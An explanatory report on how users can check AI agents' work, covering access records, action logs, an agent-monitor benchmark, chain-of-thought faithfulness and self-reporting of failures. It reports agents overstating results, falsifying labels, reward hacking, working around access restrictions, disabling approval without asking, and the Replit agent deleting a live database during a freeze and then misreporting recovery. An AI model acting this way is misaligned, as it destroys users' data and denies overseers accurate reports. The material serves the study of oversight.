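Labels such as source icons or a confidence rating seem to do little on their own. In an experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with these labels. They could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. The labels had small effects on first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Because people couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, the experiment tested how reassuring the labels were, not whether sources help people check answers.

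The eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts tied to particular claims, because these take less effort to check than a link. One participant felt that a link made it seem as if the system had really done research, even though that participant had followed links to websites that did not exist.

### Does the access fit the setting?

The agent may also have been wrong to open the salary correspondence. One way to judge this is contextual integrity, which *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that gathering and sharing information should suit the setting and follow its norms. To judge a flow of information, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind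 of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

For example, an employee emails the owner about their pay and expects the owner to keep it confidential. If the agent reads that email while paying suppliers, it brings the information into an unrelated job. The permission settings allowed this, and perhaps nobody outside the firm saw the email, but reading it for this job still breaks the terms on which the employee wrote. Similarly, a supplier's account number may go to the bank but not to another supplier. Labelling the number "sensitive" would not show who may receive it.

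The theory also explains why a connector permission is a poor substitute for knowing what the agent opened. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) criticised notifying people and asking for their consent, because this assumes they can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. The bookkeeper who connects the mailbox is in a worse position, because nobody knows at that point which messages the agent will open. The agent decides that during each run.

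Researchers have turned these ideas into tests for agents. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) test for three faults: using private items that appear next to the relevant one on the screen, sharing too much when a request is vague, and sending information to the wrong person. An invoice agent could commit all three by answering a supplier's query with the whole month's payment list and copying in another supplier. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) includes a more ordinary fault: filling in optional personal fields on a form just because the agent knows the answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that several disclosures can be harmful in combination even if each is harmless on its own.

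Disclosing what an agent opened can itself break a setting's norms about who should see what. If the agent gives the bookkeeper a full list of opened messages, the bookkeeper may learn from the subject lines who has asked for a raise. It might be better to tell the bookkeeper that the agent opened 12 messages unrelated to the invoices, and show the subject lines only to the owner.

### How people decide what an agent may read

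People often don't notice when an agent asks for data it doesn't need. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by choosing which data it needed for a request and then deciding what it could share. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either once or permanently. A quarter of the permission questions included unnecessary data, and participants saw a warning to watch for it.

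People shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people or the kinds of data. But it suggests that a permission request should say what the data is for, in terms the user can check. The bookkeeper can't judge whether "Read mailbox" is necessary, but can see that "Open the owner's salary folder to find a purchase order" probably isn't.

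People were more careful with data that was obviously sensitive, and withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of cases even when the task required them. They overshared data whose purpose was unclear, such as the name of an online workspace (88.9%). The experiment was hypothetical, and its opening questions about privacy probably made people more cautious than usual. *PrivWeb* (2025) also found that people were reluctant to give web agents passwords or confidential work information. One user said they might not know what the agent was trying to access if it displayed web code.

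Showing users an agent's work before it goes out does not reliably prevent harmful disclosure. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), people compared replies they had drafted themselves with an agent's replies. Many preferred the agent's version or found both acceptable, which raised the rate of harmful disclosure from 15.7% to 55.0%. Approval requests seem to have a similar weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved some overreach, a category that included reading private messages and bank transactions.

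Wu and colleagues propose that software should learn each user's preferences and make most of these decisions. Their model combines a user's own past choices with those of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it would have granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused. Limiting the model to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only about a quarter of requests and left the rest to the user.

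The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that granted every request in the data would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any record of a user's past decisions, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With decisions on one to four earlier queries, it reached 77.7%, so it does learn something about individual users. But it learns what people allow, which often isn't what the task needs, and a model that perfectly copied a user who overshares would overshare too. It was also weakest on some of the data that matters most to an invoice agent, with an accuracy of 81.5% for finance in general and 59.1% for payment method details.

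## What record of its actions lets a user check the work?

After finding out what the agent opened, the bookkeeper needs to know what it did. The agent made three bad payments in the invoice run. Two went to suppliers the firm had already paid, and one went to an account nobody had verified. How easily the bookkeeper can find them depends on the form of the record.

### One run in three forms

A full trace lists every action and its result in order. This run's trace has roughly 200 entries, and these eight cover the invoice with the new bank details, which came from a supplier called Marsh Paper.

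| No. | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Open invoice | €4,180, payable to account ending 7730 |
| 113 | Look up purchase order | Order found, €4,180 |
| 114 | Compare with supplier record | Amounts match; stored account ends 0412 |
| 115 | Search mailbox for "Marsh Paper bank" | One email |
| 116 | Open email | "We have changed banks. Please use the account ending 7730." |
| 117 | Edit supplier record | Account 0412 replaced by 7730 |
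| 118 | Record invoice | Saved |
| 119 | Send payment | €4,180 to account ending 7730, accepted |

A before-and-after comparison of the accounting system covers the whole run in two lines.

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh Paper, bank account | Ends 0412 | Ends 7730 |
| 37 invoices | Not recorded | Recorded and paid |

The written summary is shorter still: "Paid 37 of this month's 40 supplier invoices. Held 3 that match no purchase order."

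The summary hides the changed account. The comparison shows it in the first line but leaves out the email that prompted it, which appears at entry 116 of the trace. The duplicates are hard to find in all three. The agent recorded each one as a new invoice, so in the comparison they look like the 34 ordinary ones. In the trace, the mistake is that the agent never searched for earlier payments, and readers only notice a missing step if they expect it.

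### What each form can prove

The reading times below are rough estimates for the invoice run and assume ten seconds per entry. The list of changes has 75 entries: 37 recorded invoices, 37 payments and one edited account.

| Form | What it can prove | What it leaves out | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | What the agent asked its tools to do and what they returned | Steps it skipped, and why it acted | Over 30 minutes |
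| Live activity feed | What the agent is doing now | Whatever happened while the user looked away | As long as the run |
| List of changes | Which edits and payments the agent made | What it read, and often the old values | About 12 minutes |
| Before-and-after comparison | How the stored records differ | Reasons, order, and effects on other systems | A minute or two, if software groups routine changes |
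| Written summary | What the agent reports having done | Anything the model omitted or got wrong | Seconds |
| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote while working | Influences it did not write down | Possibly longer than the full trace |

A record is much weaker evidence if the agent writes it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In one session, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two. Comparing the log with the restaurant's own basket would have exposed the error.

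### How a complete record hides the choice that mattered

In the first of these studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm could read every step the agent took, look through screenshots and watch the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Two participants noticed this, one because they happened to be watching at the right time.

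Shortening the record can hide the same choices. In the second study, twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each format was used on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart of the invoice run (find, match, record, pay) would look reasonable too.

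The third study tested an improved checklist, linked to the trace, against the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, taking nearly four minutes per answer in both conditions. The reported averages imply that the checklist did not help them catch more errors, since they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. It did make them more confident when they missed an error, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account and ticked even requirements that the agent mistakenly reported meeting.

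Better log viewers can make particular facts much quicker to find. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' runs in an average of 44 seconds with a visual display, compared with 100 seconds with the product's normal log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took 90 seconds instead of 145. Five people who tried *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) preferred its graph to a command-line trace, although the tasks may have favoured visual search. In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the questions. Users doing real work have to think of the questions themselves, such as whether any account numbers changed in a bookkeeper's records, and that is harder than finding the answers.

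It would help if software could pick out the entries that deserve a question. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, focus on what they call consequential decisions. These are choices by the agent that affect the task's goals, its limits or the meaning of its result. The invoice agent could make all three kinds:

- It affects the goal if it decides that "this month's invoices" includes one dated last month.
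- It affects the limits if it accepts an email as sufficient proof of a new account.
- It affects the meaning of the result if it counts an invoice as matching its order when the amounts differ by 5%.

A decision can be reasonable and still belong on the list, because the user may have chosen differently.

### AgentMonBench

AgentMonBench, a benchmark Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a second AI model, which they call a monitor, can find such decisions in an agent's work and point to the evidence. It has three subsets of 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

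**Unstated requirements (SpecGAP).** The researchers started with detailed task documents and working code that followed them. They deleted 484 conditions in total, four or five from most documents, and left the code unchanged. The monitor must find important behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions. In one example, the missing condition is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models. Two separate procedures traced each deleted condition to the code that implements it, and human reviewers chose between the results or corrected them.

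**Silent substitutions (SilentSwap).** An AI model left the document unchanged and made five small changes to each project's code, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. After each change, the project's existing tests had to keep passing, while a new test written for that behaviour had to fail. The researchers also ran each new test with only the other four changes in place, to confirm that the change it targets had caused the failure. A developer who treats passing tests as proof would therefore miss every error in this subset.

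The FeedbackTrace examples come from real sessions in which a programmer later corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement. The researchers cut each record off just before that feedback. The monitor has to name the decision that the agent should have left to the user, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. This is the most realistic subset, but it can only include decisions that somebody eventually noticed.

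Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers in each subset.

### The behaviour graph

The researchers also propose arranging a record into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph before the monitor reads it. Software builds the graph without using a language model. It first cuts the record into pieces, such as one paragraph of the agent's reply or one action with its result, and gives each piece an identifier and a location. It then groups related pieces into behaviours. In the record of a run, a behaviour combines what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. In code, it combines a condition, an operation and a result. Finally, the software groups behaviours by task or function and links the groups, for example where one task refers to another or one function calls another.

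The monitor reads this arrangement and must cite the original entries that support its finding. For the invoice run, it might cite entries 116 and 117 to report that the agent changed a bank account because of one email, and recommend that someone confirm the change with the supplier. The bookkeeper could check both entries in well under a minute.

The table shows four of the benchmark's scores for each model, first with the ordinary record and then with the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1. The second column measures overlap with the right lines of code, and two other language models assigned the other scores.

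| Monitor | Unstated requirements identified | Substitutions located | Substitutions understood | Users' objections anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
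| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph improved every model's score for locating the substituted code, in most cases by more than 0.1. The gains were much smaller for understanding what had changed, at most 0.045.

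The researchers looked more closely at the failures of three monitors that used the graph: GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Depending on the monitor and the grader, they missed or only partly described between 55 and 66 of the 100 decisions that users objected to, even though they were told that every session contained one. In all of these failures, the monitor had the relevant evidence in view. The monitors also failed on 53% to 78% of the unstated requirements, mostly with the evidence in view. So the volume problem affects models as well as people, and a monitor has to both find the right entry and recognise that it matters.

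Longer records made it harder to cite a correct piece of evidence. With the ordinary record, these three monitors did so in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third.

False alarms are another weakness. In a separate test, half the examples contained no decision worth reporting. On real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of those that contained one and 84% of those that didn't, so its warnings barely help users tell the two apart. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16%. But if only one session in ten contained a decision worth reporting, GLM-5.3 would still produce about 14 false warnings for every five real ones. This is the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley described for older alarms.

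Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together with rules that made Codex stop and review its work. They ran each of five research tasks once with this addition and once without. In one task, a version of a classifier seemed to beat the baseline, with 90 correct answers out of 120 against 86. With the addition, Codex found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, and it kept the baseline. In another task, Codex had reported that a live connection to an outside service passed all four checks. The record showed that the checks had reused a stored response and that Codex had made no live request.

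These cases are examples of useful findings, but they don't show that the graph produced them, because the addition also included checklists and compulsory reviews, and there was no comparison with those alone. The benchmark also didn't test whether people make better decisions when they receive a monitor's findings, which is a serious gap given the results with the green ticks.

### Why a reasoning trace is weak evidence

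The records above mostly leave out why the agent acted. A reasoning trace may give a reason, such as "the email confirms the new account, so I will update the record". The trace proves that the model wrote those words, but it is harder to establish whether the stated reason drove the action.

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example by attributing that answer to a professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic found that reasoning traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

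Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download), 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, according to a keyword count. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

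Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to an agent's work than a hint in an exam question. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result, for example as an email chain. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between the two placements for seven models but widened it for four.

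The experiment concerned opinions and not payments, but the email about Marsh Paper's new account would reach the invoice agent in the same way.

A reader may not recognise the decisive step even when it is in the reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning on maths problems and measured how often the models reached the same final answer. In one trace, two steps in which the model checked for its own errors looked equally important, but one made no difference while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models picked out the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was achievable.

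### The case for reading it anyway

Some researchers think the hint experiments set the wrong standard. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its behaviour, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using such reasoning do this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that mentioning the hint proves little, because a model may bring it up in a final check without having relied on it.

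*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that a model's reasoning might contain enough information to monitor the model in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. On this view, a model can easily use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it has to write out difficult work.

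Results from newer models partly support this. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that every model tested had a higher rate of following simple hints without disclosing them than of choosing the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models hardly followed complex hints, which leaves little hidden influence to worry about but also few cases for seeing whether a model would disclose a complex influence. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports Anthropic's claim that its newer models use planted hints too rarely for the test to be informative, but argues that the method still mostly works. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids planted hints and still finds reasoning that omits important parts of a decision.

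Gema and colleagues measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect answers tailored to a preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning. The reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the preference came from the user's message, and nothing detectable when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

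On balance, a reasoning trace is worth keeping because it can contain warnings. If the agent wrote "I can't confirm this account, but the invoice is due today", the bookkeeper has good reason to ring the supplier. If it wrote "account verified", the bookkeeper should still look for the comparison in the trace.

### Choosing what to show by risk and reversibility

Designers often handle a large volume of recorded actions by ranking them. Yocco, in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, describes a method that sorts actions by impact and by whether someone can undo them. Renaming a file needs only a log entry. A high-impact action that the user can reverse calls for a notification and a trail to review. If the user can't reverse it, as when an agent deletes a server, the software should show the action before it happens.

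Yocco, a user-experience researcher, describes an insurance company whose system logged more than 50 events per claim. The design team hid technical events, such as contacting a backup server, and showed those that could affect the customer's payout, such as comparing the repair estimate with the car's book value. Yocco reports that this restored users' confidence but doesn't say whether users caught more mistakes.

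There seem to be no controlled tests of this kind of filter. The closest is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which selected information by requirement and assumption instead of risk. The selection made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers. A proper test would plant errors both in the actions the filter shows and in those it hides.

The sorting can also go wrong. Yocco's example of a reversible action is sending a draft to a client, but nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Judging each action separately can also miss the risk of combining them. Editing a supplier's record and then paying the account on file sent €4,180 to an unverified account, although the edit looks harmless because the bookkeeper can change it back, and the payment looks routine.

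A filter based only on risk and reversibility would show the bookkeeper all 37 payments in the invoice run, because they all move money and are hard to recover. The filter also needs to check whether something about a payment is unusual. Ordinary software could flag any payment to an account that changed during the run, and any invoice the firm has already paid. That would reduce the list to the three payments that were wrong, but only because somebody had thought of both checks in advance.

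## Do agents report their own failures, and how do users respond?

When no check anticipates a mistake, the bookkeeper depends heavily on the agent's own account. The examples below are variations on the invoice run.

| Kind of failure | What happens | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | One invoice is a damaged file that the agent can't open | "I couldn't read the invoice from Dunn Print, so I didn't pay it." |
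| Partial completion | The bank connection drops after 22 payments | "Paid 22 invoices. The other 15 are still unpaid." |
| Silent workaround | The bank refuses an €8,000 payment because of a €5,000 limit, so the agent sends two payments of €4,000 | "Paid." |
| Unnoticed error | The agent pays two bills that the firm has already paid | "Paid 37 invoices." |
| False claim of success | The agent never compares the account numbers | "I checked every account number." |

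When the agent admits a failure or honestly reports that it finished only part of the task, the bookkeeper knows where to look for the problem. Reports that don't disclose the problem give the bookkeeper no reason to check, so the bookkeeper makes later decisions on false premises, such as raising the agent's payment limit because the last run seemed to go well.

An agent that reports its errors can be better to work with than a more accurate one that doesn't. Suppose one agent gets 10 of 100 invoices wrong but reports 8 of the errors, which the bookkeeper fixes, leaving 2 in the accounts. A second agent gets only 5 wrong but reports none, so all 5 errors remain. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Clark quotes in the newsletter Import AI, consider a confident wrong number from an AI scientist worse than honest uncertainty, because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

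Users usually can't tell from the report alone whether the agent failed to notice an error or made a false claim. The trace may help, for example if the agent said it compared account numbers but the trace contains no comparison.

### How often do agents overstate their work?

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the last test.

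| Task | Models compared | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Misrepresenting whether the model had completed the work | About 30% fewer cases predicted for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | A misleading final response, such as a false report of a completed action, a check or continuing background work | Sol's rate was four times Astra's |
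| A task that needs web search, with the search tool unavailable | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | A final message that doesn't acknowledge the missing tool | Sol's rate was ten times Astra's |
| Office work blocked by a warning or access restriction | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Looking for another way to do the task despite the restriction | 64% for Sol, 19% for Astra |
| Labelling data in a simulated research project | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Falsifying labels | 36 of 100 runs for Sol, 17 of 10,000 for Astra |

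Newer models do better on these tests. On updated versions of the coding and search tests, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, also had rates nearly 8 and 16 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a bookkeeper can't work out from these ratios how many reports will be false. OpenAI also warns that the coding test's rates won't match ordinary use, because it picked difficult cases and left out the standard instructions that discourage deception. The office test counted workarounds whether or not the model told the user about them, so it doesn't show how many the model failed to disclose.

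Apollo did not treat its low rate, the most impressive-looking of these results, as substantial evidence about the model. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. In some runs, Astra repeated a false claim or withheld a correction when someone asked a follow-up question, so asking an agent whether it did the work is a poor substitute for checking.

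In the most realistic measurement, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor then checked for behaviour that departed from what the user intended. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Milder flags, which include overclaiming success and overstating confidence, were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. These flags also cover other misbehaviour, so they do not give a rate of false reports, but they do suggest that small departures from what users intend are routine.

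Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of how it was measured. The monitor assessed the models from their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent completed work less often in ChatGPT, but in its staff's coding work it found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, including fabricated research results. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. A script had inserted the expected answer instead. In tests with broken tools, the model's reasoning often noted that the tools were unavailable, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished.

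### When a misleading report contains no false statement

In an independent test, two models overstated their results without quite lying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train an AI model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

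Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reported larger gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which inflates the best score by chance. If a method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method has no effect.

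Both models recognised this in their reasoning. Fable 5 described its reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the results. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their methods were. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. They leave open whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused.

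Two write-ups on one research problem can't establish how often agents report their own failures. But the researchers had to check every result, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

### How training can reward a false report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. If the grader can't check whether the work succeeded, it rewards work that appears successful.

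As a simplified example, suppose the agent can't finish a task. Admitting this earns 0.3 points, while falsely claiming success earns 1 point if the grader accepts the claim and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a false claim with probability *d*, the claim earns 1 − *d* on average, so lying scores higher than admitting failure when the grader catches fewer than 70% of false claims. If a caught lie instead loses a point, the average falls to 1 − 2*d*, and lying scores higher only when the grader catches fewer than 35%. The developer could also give more points for honest admissions, though that might teach the agent to give up too early.

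This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a gap between the score and what its developers wanted. Owen and Bye think reward hacking probably explains the reruns. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in coding work to overeagerness to complete tasks and a permissive reading of instructions, and suspects that the model's greater persistence also contributed. OpenAI changed both its training data and its grading for Astra, so the improved results don't show which change was responsible.

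Incentives don't explain every false report. An agent can also be wrong because it lacks information, and better grading won't help much with that.

### The Replit database deletion

Replit's platform lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent must not change the app or its data. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

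On the ninth day, some of the agent's database queries returned no results. The agent then ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. It could do this because the app's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it reported that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored the instruction to wait for approval, according to Fortune (2025), but SaaStr's account describes an attempt to conceal the deletion. The agent called its action a catastrophic failure and rated it 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. It also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The model generated that explanation afterwards, so it is at best weak evidence of why the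 agent ran the commands.

The agent's next claim could have done more damage. It told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's own guide said a rollback included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to the platform's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. A user who believed the agent's confession had some reason to believe this claim too, because the agent seemed to be hiding nothing.

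Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company offered Lemkin a refund. It began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved rollback, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning-only mode, though SaaStr noted that this mode still didn't truly enforce a freeze. According to Replit's later guide, *Development and production*, the agent now works on the test database and, for most apps, reads live data through a copy that it can't change. This separation is probably the most valuable fix, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction or misreports what it did.

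Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened even with more experience, but that next time Lemkin would challenge the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

### What developers tell their models to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both companies ask for much more openness than the Replit agent showed. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to control and communicate side effects, and to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. Models should express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision. They should also be open about their actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or objectionable". A model that makes a mistake should report it without being asked and, if appropriate, try to fix it.

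In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the standards of a conscientious professional. These include staying within the authorised task and being honest about "what you did and didn't do", any mistakes, and how confident it is in its conclusions. Anthropic also rules out creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. If Claude can't see a way to do the task as specified, it may report that, which Anthropic prefers to getting around a safeguard.

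The two documents largely agree, but their wording suits different cases. OpenAI's reference to surprise fits side effects well. A bookkeeper would be surprised to learn that the agent had replaced a supplier's account number, so the agent should mention it even though the payment went through. Anthropic's wording applies most directly to the summary "Paid 37, held 3", which is true but misleading. OpenAI's document covers that case too, since it treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying.

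Measured behaviour falls short of both standards, though the gap seems to be narrowing. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only briefly, which does not meet Anthropic's standard of honesty about what it did. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly broke OpenAI's rules when it claimed to have verified the equation. OpenAI reports training Astra on many examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations, and Astra's lower rates are consistent with that training having helped. Astra still received serious flags in the simulation. In one case, when asked to set up an hourly helper for checking code, it gave the helper more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions without asking first.

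Users can hold a developer to its published rules, but they still need test results or records to know whether an agent follows them.

### What happens to trust after an error?

When an agent reports a failure, users learn that it can make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on how people react to that. In five experiments, people made or saw forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

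This result is worrying because, if users punish visible errors, they may drop an agent that admits its failures in favour of a worse one that hides them. But the model in these experiments didn't report its own errors. Participants found them by comparing forecasts with outcomes, so the experiments show how people respond to seeing an error, not how they respond when an agent admits one.

In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Bookkeepers might likewise be more willing to use an agent that lets them correct a payment before it goes out.

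Apologies can restore some trust, depending on when they come. For *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation. An apology or a promise to do better helped restore trust if it came when the robot next asked for trust, but not if it came straight after the robot's mistake. Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes, and none fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

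Explaining a failure can lead users to trust an agent more than they should. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to spot camouflaged soldiers in pictures with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable one, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. So a bookkeeper who reads "I misread the account number because the scan was blurred" may feel reassured, although the next blurred scan will cause the same error.

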